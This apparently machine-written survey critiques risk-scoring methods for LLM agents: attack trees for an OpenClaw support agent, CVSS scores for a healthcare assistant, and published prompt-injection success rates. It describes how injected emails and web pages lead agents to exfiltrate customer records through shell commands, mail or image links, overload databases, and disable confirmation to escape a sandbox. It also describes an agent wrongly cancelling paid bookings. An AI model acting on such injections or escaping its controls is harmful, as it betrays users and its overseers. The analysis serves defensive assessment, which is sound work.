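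### Stealing the customer records

In the scenario that Van hamme and colleagues examine most closely, a malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. The agent reads the email, looks up other customers' records and sends them to the attacker, all in one turn. It could send the records with a shell command, by email, or in the address of an image in its reply to the developer. Telegram would load that image automatically, which would deliver the data to the attacker's server.

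| Controls | Manipulating the model | Getting data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox without network access | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, approved list of email recipients, and removal of suspicious links from replies | High | Low | 3 |

The sandbox blocks the shell command, but email and the image link still work because they don't pass through it. A developer who turned on only the sandbox would have gained nothing by this measure. This is the most useful result in the case study, and it was found with a diagram and a tree, without using any probabilities.

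It also shows why the developer shouldn't judge controls one at a time. Any one or two of the three controls leave the score at 9, because another way out always remains. Someone who judged each control by how much it lowers the score on its own would conclude that all three are worthless.

The same reasoning raises doubts about the risk score of 3. Van hamme and colleagues say elsewhere that the browser also runs outside the sandbox and offers ways to get data out that the sandbox doesn't affect. Neither of the added controls restricts the browser. If the agent can still open a web address that contains customer data, that vector stays High and the risk stays at 9.

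The list of approved recipients has a problem too, because the attacker in this scenario is a customer and the agent's job is to answer customers. If the list includes customers, the agent can put the stolen records in its reply, but if it leaves them out, the agent can't do customer support. The developer would need a narrower rule, such as letting the agent draft replies but not send them.

Even the sandbox needs an exception, since a container with no network access presumably can't reach the live database either. The researchers acknowledge in their discussion of the database scenarios that the tool needs access to the database to work.

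### Losing the database with and without an attacker

Two other scenarios concern the database. In the first, a competitor hides instructions in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The instructions make the agent run a query so large that the database stops responding, and the booking platform and payments stop working too. One such query pairs each booking with every booking in the table, so 100,000 bookings would produce 10 billion rows. The risk is 9 by default. It falls to 3 if the database cuts off long queries, limits the number of connections and rejects queries estimated to need too many resources.

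The second scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a query that runs without errors but leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so it also cancels paid bookings of that age. Customers get cancellation notices, the payment system tries to issue refunds, and the revenue reports are wrong.

An accident fits into the tree because it follows the same steps as an attack, except that "unexpected behavior by the model" replaces "manipulating the model". The harmful action still has to go through. The vector gets an inherent likelihood, the chance that the mistake happens, instead of a capability fit. The experts rated this likelihood Moderate for a hallucination (an invented or mistaken output). OpenClaw runs its tool calls without asking for confirmation, so the harmful action is rated High and the mistake is the limiting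 factor. The risk is 6, and it falls to 3 if the agent's database account is read-only.

Van hamme and colleagues describe harm on this scale without an attacker as a qualitatively new category of risk. That seems too strong, since human developers also forget conditions in database queries, and the NIST list of threat sources that MATRA uses already includes user error. But they are right that anyone assessing an agent should take accidents as seriously as attacks. A tree with only attackers would miss this scenario, and a filter for prompt injection would not prevent it.

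The rule for combining vectors suits accidents less well than attacks. It takes the highest rating because an attacker chooses the easiest vector. Nobody chooses between accidents, so every way the agent can make a mistake adds to the overall chance of an accident, as does every repeated request. If the agent writes a damaging query once in a thousand requests, and the developer makes ten such requests a day, the chance of at least one damaging query in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 97%. The case study doesn't specify whether "Moderate" describes one request or a year of them.

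The read-only account also has a drawback that the score doesn't include, which is that the agent can't cancel even the bookings it was supposed to cancel. The researchers suggest instead having the developer confirm each change before it becomes permanent. A read-only account only helps if the agent has no other way to write to the database. The credentials in its working folder might give it one, so the developer should remove or replace them.

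The sandbox doesn't help in either database scenario. Each needs a different control in the database itself, because a limit on long queries wouldn't have saved the paid bookings, and a read-only account can still run a query that is far too large.

### Checking the scores

The lower scores are hard to reproduce from the published tables. In the second table, a high fit and a low residual likelihood give a Moderate result. Even an effective control therefore can't bring a high-fit attack, one that is easy for the attacker, down to Low, and the risk of a High-impact scenario stays at 6. The published score of 3 requires every vector for the second objective to have a moderate or low fit.

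For the customer, whose capability is low, this means that every way of getting the data out must require at least moderate skill. That is possible, although the paper also describes the attack as requiring no technical sophistication beyond writing a convincing message. The implication is less plausible for the competitor, whose capability is moderate. Such an attacker is a high fit for every vector except those that require high skill, so each of the oversized queries would have to require high skill, even though beginners write queries like these by accident.

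The accident tree doesn't follow the table, which gives High for a Moderate inherent likelihood and a High residual likelihood. The researchers keep the result at Moderate because they treat the inherent likelihood as an upper limit, although they describe their method as using the same table for accidents and attacks.

| Scenario | Published risk, before and after controls | Risk from the table, if the attacks are easy for the attacker |
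|---|---|---|
| Customer records stolen | 9, then 3 | 9, then 6 |
| Database overloaded | 9, then 3 | 9, then 6 |
| Bookings corrupted by accident | 6, then 3 | 9, then 6 |

Taking the lower of the two grades is a simpler rule that gives all the published scores under the same assumption. It also makes more sense, because an attack that a control stops nearly every time is unlikely to succeed, no matter how easy it is to try.

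The impact rating for the accident is also inconsistent. The researchers rate accidental damage to the database as Moderate and deliberate damage as High, but they use High to score the accident. This follows their rule that a scenario takes the worst rating from any threat source, which is odd here because the tree covers only one source. With a Moderate impact, the risk would be 4 without the read-only account and 2 with it.

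The same controls help under either rule. The sandbox alone does not lower the risk to the customer records, and the database controls lower the risk in their own scenarios. But an owner who had decided to accept "moderate" risks and fix "high" ones would stop at a score of 3 and keep working at a score of 6.

### What a drop from 9 to 3 means

The score falls by two-thirds, from 9 to 3, but how far the risk falls depends on the probabilities behind the grades. *strideSEA* (2025), another method that uses attack trees, assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to Low, Moderate and High. With those values and independent steps, the theft of customer records would succeed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time before the controls and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time afterwards, a cut of almost nine-tenths. But *strideSEA* chose its numbers to fit the descriptions of the grades, and suggests only that a Low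 probability should be under about 0.3. If Low were 0.2, the attack would still succeed 18% of the time. MATRA doesn't assign any probabilities, which at least avoids implying that somebody has measured them.

The developer can't work out an expected loss without probabilities, an estimate of how often anyone tries the attack, and a sum of money in place of "High". A theft that costs the business $50,000 and one that bankrupts it could both be rated High impact and get the same score.

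The scores also can't show whether a control is worth adopting. The lowest possible score for a High-impact scenario is 3, so a control that lets through one attack in ten and another that lets through one in a million could both receive that score. Once getting data out is rated Low, adding a second layer of defense, such as a filter that stops half of all injections, would leave the score unchanged, although it would halve successful thefts if the two steps are independent.

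The paper's main recommendation is to rely more on architectural controls, such as restricted tools and permissions, than on filters for prompt injection. The case study doesn't compare the two, because the researchers assume that no control affects injection in these trees. Its likelihood is High before and after every change, so only the other objective can lower the score. The argument for the recommendation comes from earlier research, particularly work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past existing defenses.

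### Missing branches and uncertain ratings

Van hamme and colleagues concede that a tree contains only attacks that the analyst knows about or the catalogs list. They argue that its structure makes gaps easy to locate, because when someone discovers a new technique, the analyst can see at once which objectives and scenarios it affects. This is an advantage over a flat list of threats, but it helps only after the technique has been discovered.

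Attacks that cross from one tree to another are easier to miss. The case study accounts for the sandbox by lowering the ratings on some leaves, but has no branch for an attacker who disables it. MITRE (2026), whose public catalog of attacks on AI systems is one of MATRA's sources, describes how an attacker who had compromised OpenClaw could change its settings to turn off user confirmation, then break out of its environment and run commands directly on the computer. The case study includes weakened security settings only as a separate scenario. In an attack-defense tree, changing the settings would appear as an attack on the sandbox, and would let the attacker use the shell to get data out.

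Controls can also have flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) classifies 470 security advisories about OpenClaw and finds recurring design flaws in several layers, including the component that applies its shell command policy. It also finds that attackers can chain flaws in different layers.

The researchers also admit that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact. They sensibly recommend looking at the full attack surface, meaning all the feasible vectors, alongside the easiest path. But they give no formula for this, so an analyst has to read through the vectors and form an impression. They haven't tried the method on systems where several agents pass messages to each other, and they leave privacy-specific threats to other methods.

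To address the subjectivity of expert judgment, the case study uses only three grades and records each one so that others can challenge it. Coarse grades hide small disagreements but give the remaining ones a larger effect on the score. A change of one grade in the limiting objective moves a High-impact scenario from 9 to 6, or from 6 to 3. Experts could reasonably disagree, for instance, about whether an output filter would catch customer data inside an image address. OpenClaw's own threat model lists "output filtering" as the protection on the agent's replies, while the case study rates the image link in those replies as if nothing would stop it.

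A test could settle that question, and Van hamme and colleagues suggest using red-teaming data to improve the ratings. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, other researchers ran 88 attack cases against a live copy of OpenClaw. To use such results in MATRA, somebody would first have to decide what success rate counts as "Moderate".

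## Case study: a healthcare assistant scored with vulnerability data

The ratings in the OpenClaw case study came from people's judgment of one system. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) draw attack-defense trees for a healthcare assistant and take the leaf values from public records of known software flaws. They use the resulting scores to compare packages of defenses. The assistant is a typical design rather than a running product, and they didn't attack it, so the study demonstrates the scoring method without testing whether the scores are right.

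### The assistant and its attackers

Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. The system's agent, an orchestrator, plans the task, fetches health records, calls outside tools such as translators and medical databases, and prompts a language model. Each of three attacker goals has its own tree: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and cutting off access to them. The tree for medical procedures has five branches, any of which is enough to achieve the goal: prompt injection, weak session handling, manipulation of the orchestrator, tampering with the model, and interception of web traffic.

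In most branches, the attacker must first gain a foothold, such as a clinician's login, and then use it, for example by entering a malicious prompt.

The same two researchers graded the risks of the first goal by hand in a companion study. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
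|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorized procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

This ranks the risks clearly, but the researchers based the ranking on their own judgment and left checking it with healthcare and security experts to future work. The CVSS study is an attempt to base likelihood on values that others have published.

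### Borrowing a score from a known flaw

For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a similar flaw in the CVE list, a public catalog of known software flaws, and copy four of its CVSS values. Multiplied together, these give the flaw's exploitability, a measure of how easy it is to use:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The weights come from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* (FIRST is the nonprofit that maintains CVSS):

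| Factor | Question | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | From where can the attacker reach the flaw? | Any network 0.85, nearby network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical contact 0.2 |
| AC, attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | No (low complexity) 0.77, yes (high complexity) 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, ordinary user 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
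| UI, user interaction | Does somebody else have to do something? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |

A flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet, reliably and without an account or another person's help, has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest value the formula can give.

An OR node takes the highest exploitability among its children, and an AND or SAND node takes the lowest. These are the rules for minimum skill with highest and lowest swapped, because a higher exploitability score means an easier attack. As with minimum skill, shared steps don't distort the result.

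Nagaraja and Bahsi add impact only at the root of the tree. Hijacking a session is equally hard whether the attacker wants to alter a treatment or steal records, but the harm differs, and adding harm at every step would count it several times. For each goal, they set the most important of the three kinds of impact in CVSS (on confidentiality, integrity and availability) to "high" and the other two to "none", which gives an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place.

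The rule of taking the lowest value can count an obstacle that the attacker has already passed. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* describes a remote attacker who uses one flaw to get an ordinary user's access to a machine, then a second flaw to take it over. The second flaw requires local access, which the first has already supplied, so the guide gives the chain the first flaw's exploitability, 2.84. The resulting base score is 8.8, whereas using the lower exploitability, 1.83, would give 7.8. This problem doesn't affect the prompt-injection path, because the injection itself has the highest possible exploitability.

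### The prompt-injection path

In the tree, an attacker can get control of what reaches the language model in five ways:

| Way in | Exploitability | Attack complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on a user's machine | 3.89 | Low |
| Hijacked user account | 2.84 | Low |
| Malicious user | 2.84 | Low |
| Intercepted web traffic | 2.22 | High |
| Stolen key to the software interface | 2.07 | Low |

Malware is the easiest option, so this part of the path gets 3.89. The attacker then injects instructions, either directly or through an outside source such as a translator. Both kinds of injection can be done over a network without privileges or help from a user. Four of the five ways in have low attack complexity, and both kinds of injection take that majority rating, so the injection also gets 3.89.

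The path's value is the lower of the two values, min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89. Adding the impact of 3.60 gives 7.49, which rounds up to a base score of 7.5, or "high".

### Four defense packages

A defense can change one or more of the four factors. Nagaraja and Bahsi model a prompt filter as raising attack complexity from low to high, and a human approval step as adding user interaction. Logging and alerts leave exploitability unchanged because they don't make an individual attack harder. That is reasonable, but it means a hospital can't use the scores to choose between better monitoring and a better filter.

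| Package | Ways in | Injection | Whole path | Base score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' machines | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Prompt guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

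Protecting users' machines helps only a little because the attacker can hijack an account instead. Adding human approval to entry points that are already hardened does not change the score, because those entry points already limit the path's score to 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage because it shows defenders where the bottleneck is and keeps them from adding redundant controls. Nagaraja and Bahsi would still add human approval to the most dangerous actions as a last resort. This is sensible because, as with MATRA's ratings, a second layer of defense can prevent harm without changing the score.

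None of these packages improves the score for the attacker's goal, because the root is an OR node and three of the other branches, including tampering with the model, also have an exploitability of 3.89. A hospital that bought the most expensive package for prompt injection would still have a score of 7.5 for interference with medical procedures. It would have to treat all four branches to lower that score.

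The cost levels run from 1 to 4 and combine engineering work, new infrastructure, operational effort and inconvenience to users. Level 1 is a minor configuration change that users don't notice, and level 4 is an organization-wide program. Nagaraja and Bahsi say that these levels are ranks, which each organization would have to translate into its own budget. Because ranks can't be added, two level-2 controls can't be assumed to cost as much as one level-4 control.

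The ranges in the table are therefore misleading if read as prices. Hardening all five ways in includes the protection for users' machines plus five more controls, so it must cost more than that protection alone. Yet the table lists it at "2–3" and the smaller package at "3". One of the study's research questions is which controls reduce exploitability most per unit of cost. Ranks are not enough to answer that or to compute a Pareto front of total spending.

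The scores don't help much with choosing between controls in the same package either. One of the guardrail package's three controls, separating instructions from other text with clear markers, is at level 1 and is enough by itself to raise attack complexity to high. By the study's rules, it accounts for the whole fall to 2.22, and the other two controls don't lower the score any further.

### An attacker who skips the first step

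The results for the packages assume that every injection begins with one of the five ways in, but an indirect injection doesn't have to. In an example from the companion study, Nagaraja and Bahsi describe an attacker who hides an instruction in an outside source, which the system uses without cleaning. The assistant reads the instruction and recommends a dangerous drug. The attacker hasn't hijacked an account, infected a laptop or stolen a key, so hardening those ways in wouldn't help.

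The tree in the CVSS study puts indirect injection behind the same five ways in as direct injection. If it were a separate route with the same exploitability of 3.89, the packages would compare differently:

| Package | Published base score | Base score with indirect injection as a separate route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Protect users' machines | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Harden all five ways in | 5.3 | 7.5 |
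| Prompt guardrails only | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Harden all five ways in and require human approval | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Hardening all five ways in would go from being better than guardrails to being useless by this measure, and adding human approval to it would now make a large difference. (The last score assumes, as the published table does, that the combined package also raises the injection's attack complexity. With human approval alone, it would be 6.5.)

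The value of 3.89 may be too high for some sources, such as a hospital's own database, where planting text is much harder for an attacker than on a public web page. But the position of one node in the tree determines which package looks best, and choosing the CVSS values more carefully would not reveal a mistake in that position.

### Thirteen scores of 7.5

Of the 15 branches in the three trees, 13 have a base score of 7.5. The exceptions are flooding the assistant with prompts, at 6.5, and intercepting web traffic, at 5.9. A team would therefore learn almost nothing from the scores about which branch to deal with first.

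Nagaraja and Bahsi say they chose attacks that are possible over a network and usually need no privileges, and gave every goal a single "high" impact. The highest possible score is then 7.5, which combines the maximum exploitability of 3.89 with an impact of 3.60. The OR rule also makes this score more likely, because a branch reaches it if any one of its alternatives has an exploitability of 3.89, and a more detailed tree has more alternatives.

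The companion study grades likelihoods for the same system by hand and ranks the attacks differently. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate prompt injection at 4 because it requires only access to the assistant. They rate tampering with the model at 2 or 3 because the attacker needs access to its weights or training pipeline. In the CVSS study, the two are tied at 3.89. Intercepting web traffic gets a 3 by hand, equal to or above tampering, but has the lowest CVSS score. The hand grades may be wrong, but rating prompt injection as more likely than model tampering is more plausible than rating them equally.

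Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the starting score matters less than how much adding defenses changes it. They also point out that the trees show where each weakness lies. For example, prompt injection depends on users' devices and weak guardrails, while manipulation of the orchestrator depends on missing integrity checks. This information is useful to an engineer, but it comes from the tree and doesn't depend on the scores.

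The changes in score distinguish between defenses for the same branch, subject to the problem with indirect injection, but they differ little between branches. The only other branch with published packages is manipulation of the orchestrator, which also starts at 3.89. Its four packages reduce exploitability to 2.84, 1.62, 1.62 and 1.62, compared with 2.84, 1.62, 2.22 and 1.62 for prompt injection. Only the third package, which leaves the attacker's ways in unchanged, gives a different result.

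The chosen impacts also treat all three goals as equally bad, since a manipulated treatment, a leak of records and an outage each get an impact of 3.60. CVSS lets analysts adjust for this, and FIRST advises them to rate the need for integrity as high on devices whose data people use directly to make health decisions. That multiplies the integrity weight by 1.5, which raises the impact to 6.42 × 0.84 = 5.39 and the score for prompt injection to 9.3, or "critical". An analyst could make similar adjustments for confidentiality and availability, and the three goals would then get different impacts if the hospital's needs for these properties differed.

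### An extra way in that lowers the score

Because of the majority vote on attack complexity, giving the attacker an additional way in can lower the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi don't discuss this, although it follows from their formulas.

A vote among the ways in sets the complexity of the injection. The injection gets low complexity if more of them have low complexity than high, and high complexity otherwise, including in a tie. The vote is meant to reflect how a foothold affects the next step, since some footholds are stable while others depend on rare timing and make the injection harder too.

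Suppose that malware on a user's machine is the only way in. It has an exploitability of 3.89 and low complexity, so the injection gets 3.89 as well, and the path has a base score of 7.5. Now suppose the attacker can also intercept web traffic, which has an exploitability of 2.22 and high complexity:

- The easiest way in is still malware, max(3.89, 2.22) = 3.89.
- The vote is a tie, so the injection gets high complexity and its exploitability falls to 2.22.
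- The path gets min(3.89, 2.22) = 2.22, and the base score is 5.9.

The attacker has lost nothing, since the malware works as it did before. But the score has fallen from 7.5 to 5.9, the same drop that the guardrail package produced. If the defender then blocked the interception of web traffic, the score would return to 7.5.

Setting ties to high lowers the score, because high complexity means a harder attack. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this choice conservative, but it favors the defender. Setting ties to low would correct this example, but a second difficult way in would give high complexity a majority and lower the score again. The mistake is using a vote, because an attacker uses one way in and the difficulty of the others is irrelevant. Scoring each way in with its own complexity and taking the highest result would avoid this, because an extra option can't lower a maximum.

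The published scores for the prompt-injection path don't depend on the vote's flaw. Low complexity wins the vote clearly at the start, and once the defender has hardened all five ways in, those five limit the path to 1.62 whichever way the vote goes. The flaw does affect one of the study's illustrations, in which a system has two ways in, both with low complexity, and the defender hardens one. The vote then ties, which reduces the exploitability of the injection from 2.84 to 1.62, although the attacker can still use the other way in. Nagaraja and Bahsi present this reduction as a benefit of the defense.

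FIRST treated a much smaller reversal in CVSS 3.0 as a defect. Raising one impact value from low to high could lower a score from 5.6 to 5.5, so FIRST changed the formula in version 3.1.

### Do the borrowed flaws resemble the attack steps?

Nagaraja and Bahsi require a borrowed flaw to match the technique in the attack step. It should also match the attacker's location, the privileges required and the need for user interaction. Those are three of the four values the flaw is meant to supply, so an analyst who already knows them can learn only the attack complexity from the flaw's record. For an injection, the majority vote replaces even that value. The record is still useful as documentation, because a reader can look up the flaw and dispute the match, but it isn't independent evidence of how hard the step is.

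A CVSS score also doesn't measure how likely a flaw is to exist, because FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found it. The score of 3.89 for malware on a user's machine therefore reflects how easy certain flaws are to exploit on machines that have them, not how many clinicians' machines have them. Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability to approximate the likelihood of an attack, which leaves out both the chance that the weakness is present and the chance that anyone tries to exploit it. They argue that estimates without such a large database would be vaguer. That may be true, but FIRST's guide warns against using CVSS alone to assess risk.

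Attack complexity fits language models particularly badly. Low complexity means an attacker can expect "repeatable success", which makes sense for a bug that works every time, but a prompt injection may work in half of attempts, like the email attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI reported. An analyst has to rate its complexity as either low or high, which gives a score of 3.89 or 2.22. A filter that stops 20% of injections and one that stops 99% could both count as a change from low to high.

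Some of the defenses also fit CVSS metrics poorly. The study models strong multi-factor authentication as raising the privileges required from ordinary user to administrator, but an attacker who gets past the extra login step still needs only the clinician's ordinary account. Human approval counts as user interaction, the same value CVSS gives an attack that requires somebody to click a link. Approval would therefore reduce exploitability by 27% whether the doctor reviews a prescription carefully or approves everything.

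Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that CVSS 3.1 cannot directly represent several kinds of attack on language models, such as running up the cost of the service or trapping an agent in a loop of tool calls. The flaw they chose for prompt flooding had no official version 3.1 score, so they derived one. They suggest repeating the analysis with version 4.0, which has more detailed measures of what an attack requires.

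### CVSS and attacks on language models

Earlier research had questioned whether CVSS suits these attacks. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three other scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. Three language models scored every attack, and the researchers checked the models' reasoning and averaged the results. The researchers conclude that the scores vary too little to distinguish the attacks well, especially in systems like CVSS that offer only a few fixed values for each factor.

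All eight prompt injections are possible over a network, need no privileges, have a high impact on integrity and don't affect availability, so they share four of the eight factors in a CVSS base score. Their final scores still range from 5.9 ("medium") to 9.3 ("critical") because the other factors differ.

A CVSS factor can vary little across attacks and still be accurate. If all eight attacks arrive over a network, the factor that records how an attack arrives should have the same value for all of them. To show that CVSS ranks the attacks wrongly, researchers would need to compare its scores with another measure, such as how often the attacks succeed or how much harm they do.

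The scores are also uncertain. The models' CVSS values fully matched the official ones for seven of nine known software flaws, but the models may have seen those official values in training. Under one of the other scoring systems, GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores and changed them only after the researchers asked for distinct evaluations. Averaging the scores of three models probably also hid some real differences. A few published scores don't follow from the values printed beside them. For example, two jailbreaks (attacks that get around a model's safety rules) have a CVSS score of 7.2, but the formula gives 5.8.

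Nagaraja and Bahsi cite this study and reply that the problem comes from scoring attacks in isolation. They argue that CVSS scores can distinguish attacks once a tree combines them into paths through a whole system. Their own results suggest otherwise, since Mansour Bahar and Wazan's eight prompt injections have six different scores, while the 15 branches of the healthcare trees have only three. Some of the lost variation comes from fixing the impacts in advance, and some from taking the highest value at every OR node.

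The two studies also disagree about indirect prompt injection. Mansour Bahar and Wazan rated one well-known version of the attack as highly complex and dependent on user action, which makes its exploitability 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi use 3.89. The difference is as large as the effect of hardening all five entry points. Either set of values could be right, depending on the agent. The attack needs no user action if the assistant reads every incoming email automatically, but it does if the assistant opens web pages only on request. Researchers can find out how reliably the injection works by trying it.

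## Measured attack rates and costs as inputs to a tree

Since 2025, researchers and competition entrants have attacked AI agents about two million times in published tests. The success rates from these tests are better evidence than an expert's grade or a borrowed CVSS score. But each rate was measured for a particular agent, attack and attacker, so an analyst who copies one from a paper onto a leaf can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

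Even early tests gave a wide range of results. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, all now old, by putting attacks into the replies that agents get from their tools. Attempts to steal the user's data worked 78% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Attempts to change the task worked 10% to 51% of the time, and attempts to alter the agent's answer 7% to 37%. Larger models weren't consistently safer. Data theft worked less often on the large version of Qwen2.5 than on the small one (78% against 94%), but attempts to alter the answer worked more often (37% against 28%).

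So the tree needs a separate prompt injection leaf, or at least a separate value, for each thing the attacker wants the agent to do. Tests on a newer model also support this. *MetaPI* (2026) reports that attacks that deflect one of the agent's actions succeed more often than attacks that inject a new action, although deflection attacks apply to fewer tasks.

### One attempt and many

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

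A rate of 0.5% looks safe until one counts the attempts. Participants made about 12,000 against Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. The attacker's chance over many attempts is what matters for a leaf, and it is tempting to calculate it from the rate for one attempt. If the attempts were independent, an average of 324 per scenario at 0.5% each would give:

1 − 0.995³²⁴ = 80%

The true figure was 13 out of 37, or 35%. This calculation assumes that every scenario is equally easy, while the successes were concentrated in about a third of them. (The comparison is rough, because participants chose which scenarios to attack.)

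The calculation can also be wrong in the other direction. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes on what had worked. Each agent had 20 tries, so the group had 320. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the results were:

| Model under attack | Scenarios broken within 150 tries | Scenarios broken within 320 tries |
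|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |

If the chance of success per attempt had stayed constant, a 13% success rate after 150 attempts would have meant at most 1 − 0.87^(320/150) = 26% after 320. The attackers reached 34%, probably because they learned from their failures, although with only 100 scenarios some of the difference could be luck. Measuring success at several numbers of attempts is therefore safer than calculating it from one.

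For the 34% figure, Kurakin and colleagues counted a success when the agent made one specified tool call that was unrelated to its task and not necessarily harmful. They also turned off the defenses that Google runs outside the model. The figure therefore isn't the chance that a Gemini user comes to harm.

An "attempt" can mean different things. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier and larger competition, in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. The published average is 12.7%, apparently because it divides by user sessions rather than attempts. The published rate is 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The organizers then selected the best attacks and ran them again. One query made the agents break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios,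 and ten queries did so in nearly all scenarios for most models. An analyst could take 3%, 13%, 27% or nearly 100% as the success rate from the same competition.

Where the attempts take place also matters. An attacker who sends 200 suspicious emails to one company will probably attract attention, but one with access to the model the company uses can make 200 attempts in private and send only the one that worked. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models the attacks had originally broken. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to break.

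A tree can represent this as a SAND node with two steps. The attacker first develops a working attack, which takes many attempts and costs money, and then delivers it, with perhaps a 50% chance of success. Assigning 0.5% to the delivery step would make the system look a hundred times safer than it is against a prepared attacker. But 50% may be too high for a real target, because the competition let attackers read the agent's whole conversation before writing their text.

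### Attackers who adapt

Many published rates come from fixed attacks, which researchers wrote once and reuse against every defense. A defense can block all of these and still fail against somebody who changes the wording. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 people. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. On a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition's participants collectively succeeded every time.

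These attackers had a lot of computing power, but a cheap attacker can also do much better than the fixed attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave a language model six rounds to revise each attack, and told it only whether the attack had worked. Both studies tested PIGuard and ProtectAI, two filters that scan incoming text for injections:

| Filter | Fixed attacks | Six rounds of revision | Heavier search |
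|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 28% | 71% |
| ProtectAI | 7% | 15% | Over 90% |

The first two columns come from Ma and colleagues, who used the old model GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The last comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose attacker could also see how confident the filter was. The setups differ too much for an exact comparison, but a defender would choose different defenses for a leaf of 0% than for one of 71%. Neither measurement is wrong. The 0% applies to an attacker who copies old attacks from the internet, as many real attackers may do.

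Some high attack success rates come from tests that leave out cases that are hard to attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50% for adaptive attacks against defenses that do well against fixed attacks. Those tests used 40 cases from a subset already known to be vulnerable, so 50% is not a typical rate.

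Defenses that limit what the agent can do have resisted attacks better than filters have. One of them, Progent, allows only the tool calls that a policy permits. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a standard attack got past it 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one only 2.6%. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, so this is weak evidence about a determined attacker. But the automated search by Ma and colleagues also succeeded only 7.7% of the time against Progent. This supports the advice in the OpenClaw case study to rely on restricted tools and permissions more than on filters, which the case study didn't test. However, restrictions can also keep the agent from completing ordinary tasks. A similar defense called DRIFT lowered the completion rate for these tasks by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude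 Haiku 4.5.

A test also can't reveal attacks that its attacker isn't capable of finding. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 4 Argon with three older Gemini models, and none of them broke any of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries. Zero successes in 100 would suggest that the true rate was probably below 3%, but that estimate accounts only for chance, not for a better attacker. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the rate was 13%. Refusals can also lower the measured rate. A GPT model that *MetaPI* used as an attacker succeeded only 29% of the time because it often refused to write the attacks.

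### The same attack on different agents

The software around the model also affects the result. In *CoSA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load for a task. They gave agents 288 business tasks, then repeated them with a few added skills chosen to cause trouble in combination. Each added skill passed a security check on its own, and the additions made up at most 5% of the available skills. Across five models and three agent frameworks, the share of runs that broke a policy rose from 35.0% to 58.5%.

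The increase depended on the combination of model and framework. It was 8 percentage points for GPT-5.6 in OpenCode and 35 for MiniMax-M3 in OpenHands. An analyst who tested one combination and used the result for another could be wrong by a factor of four.

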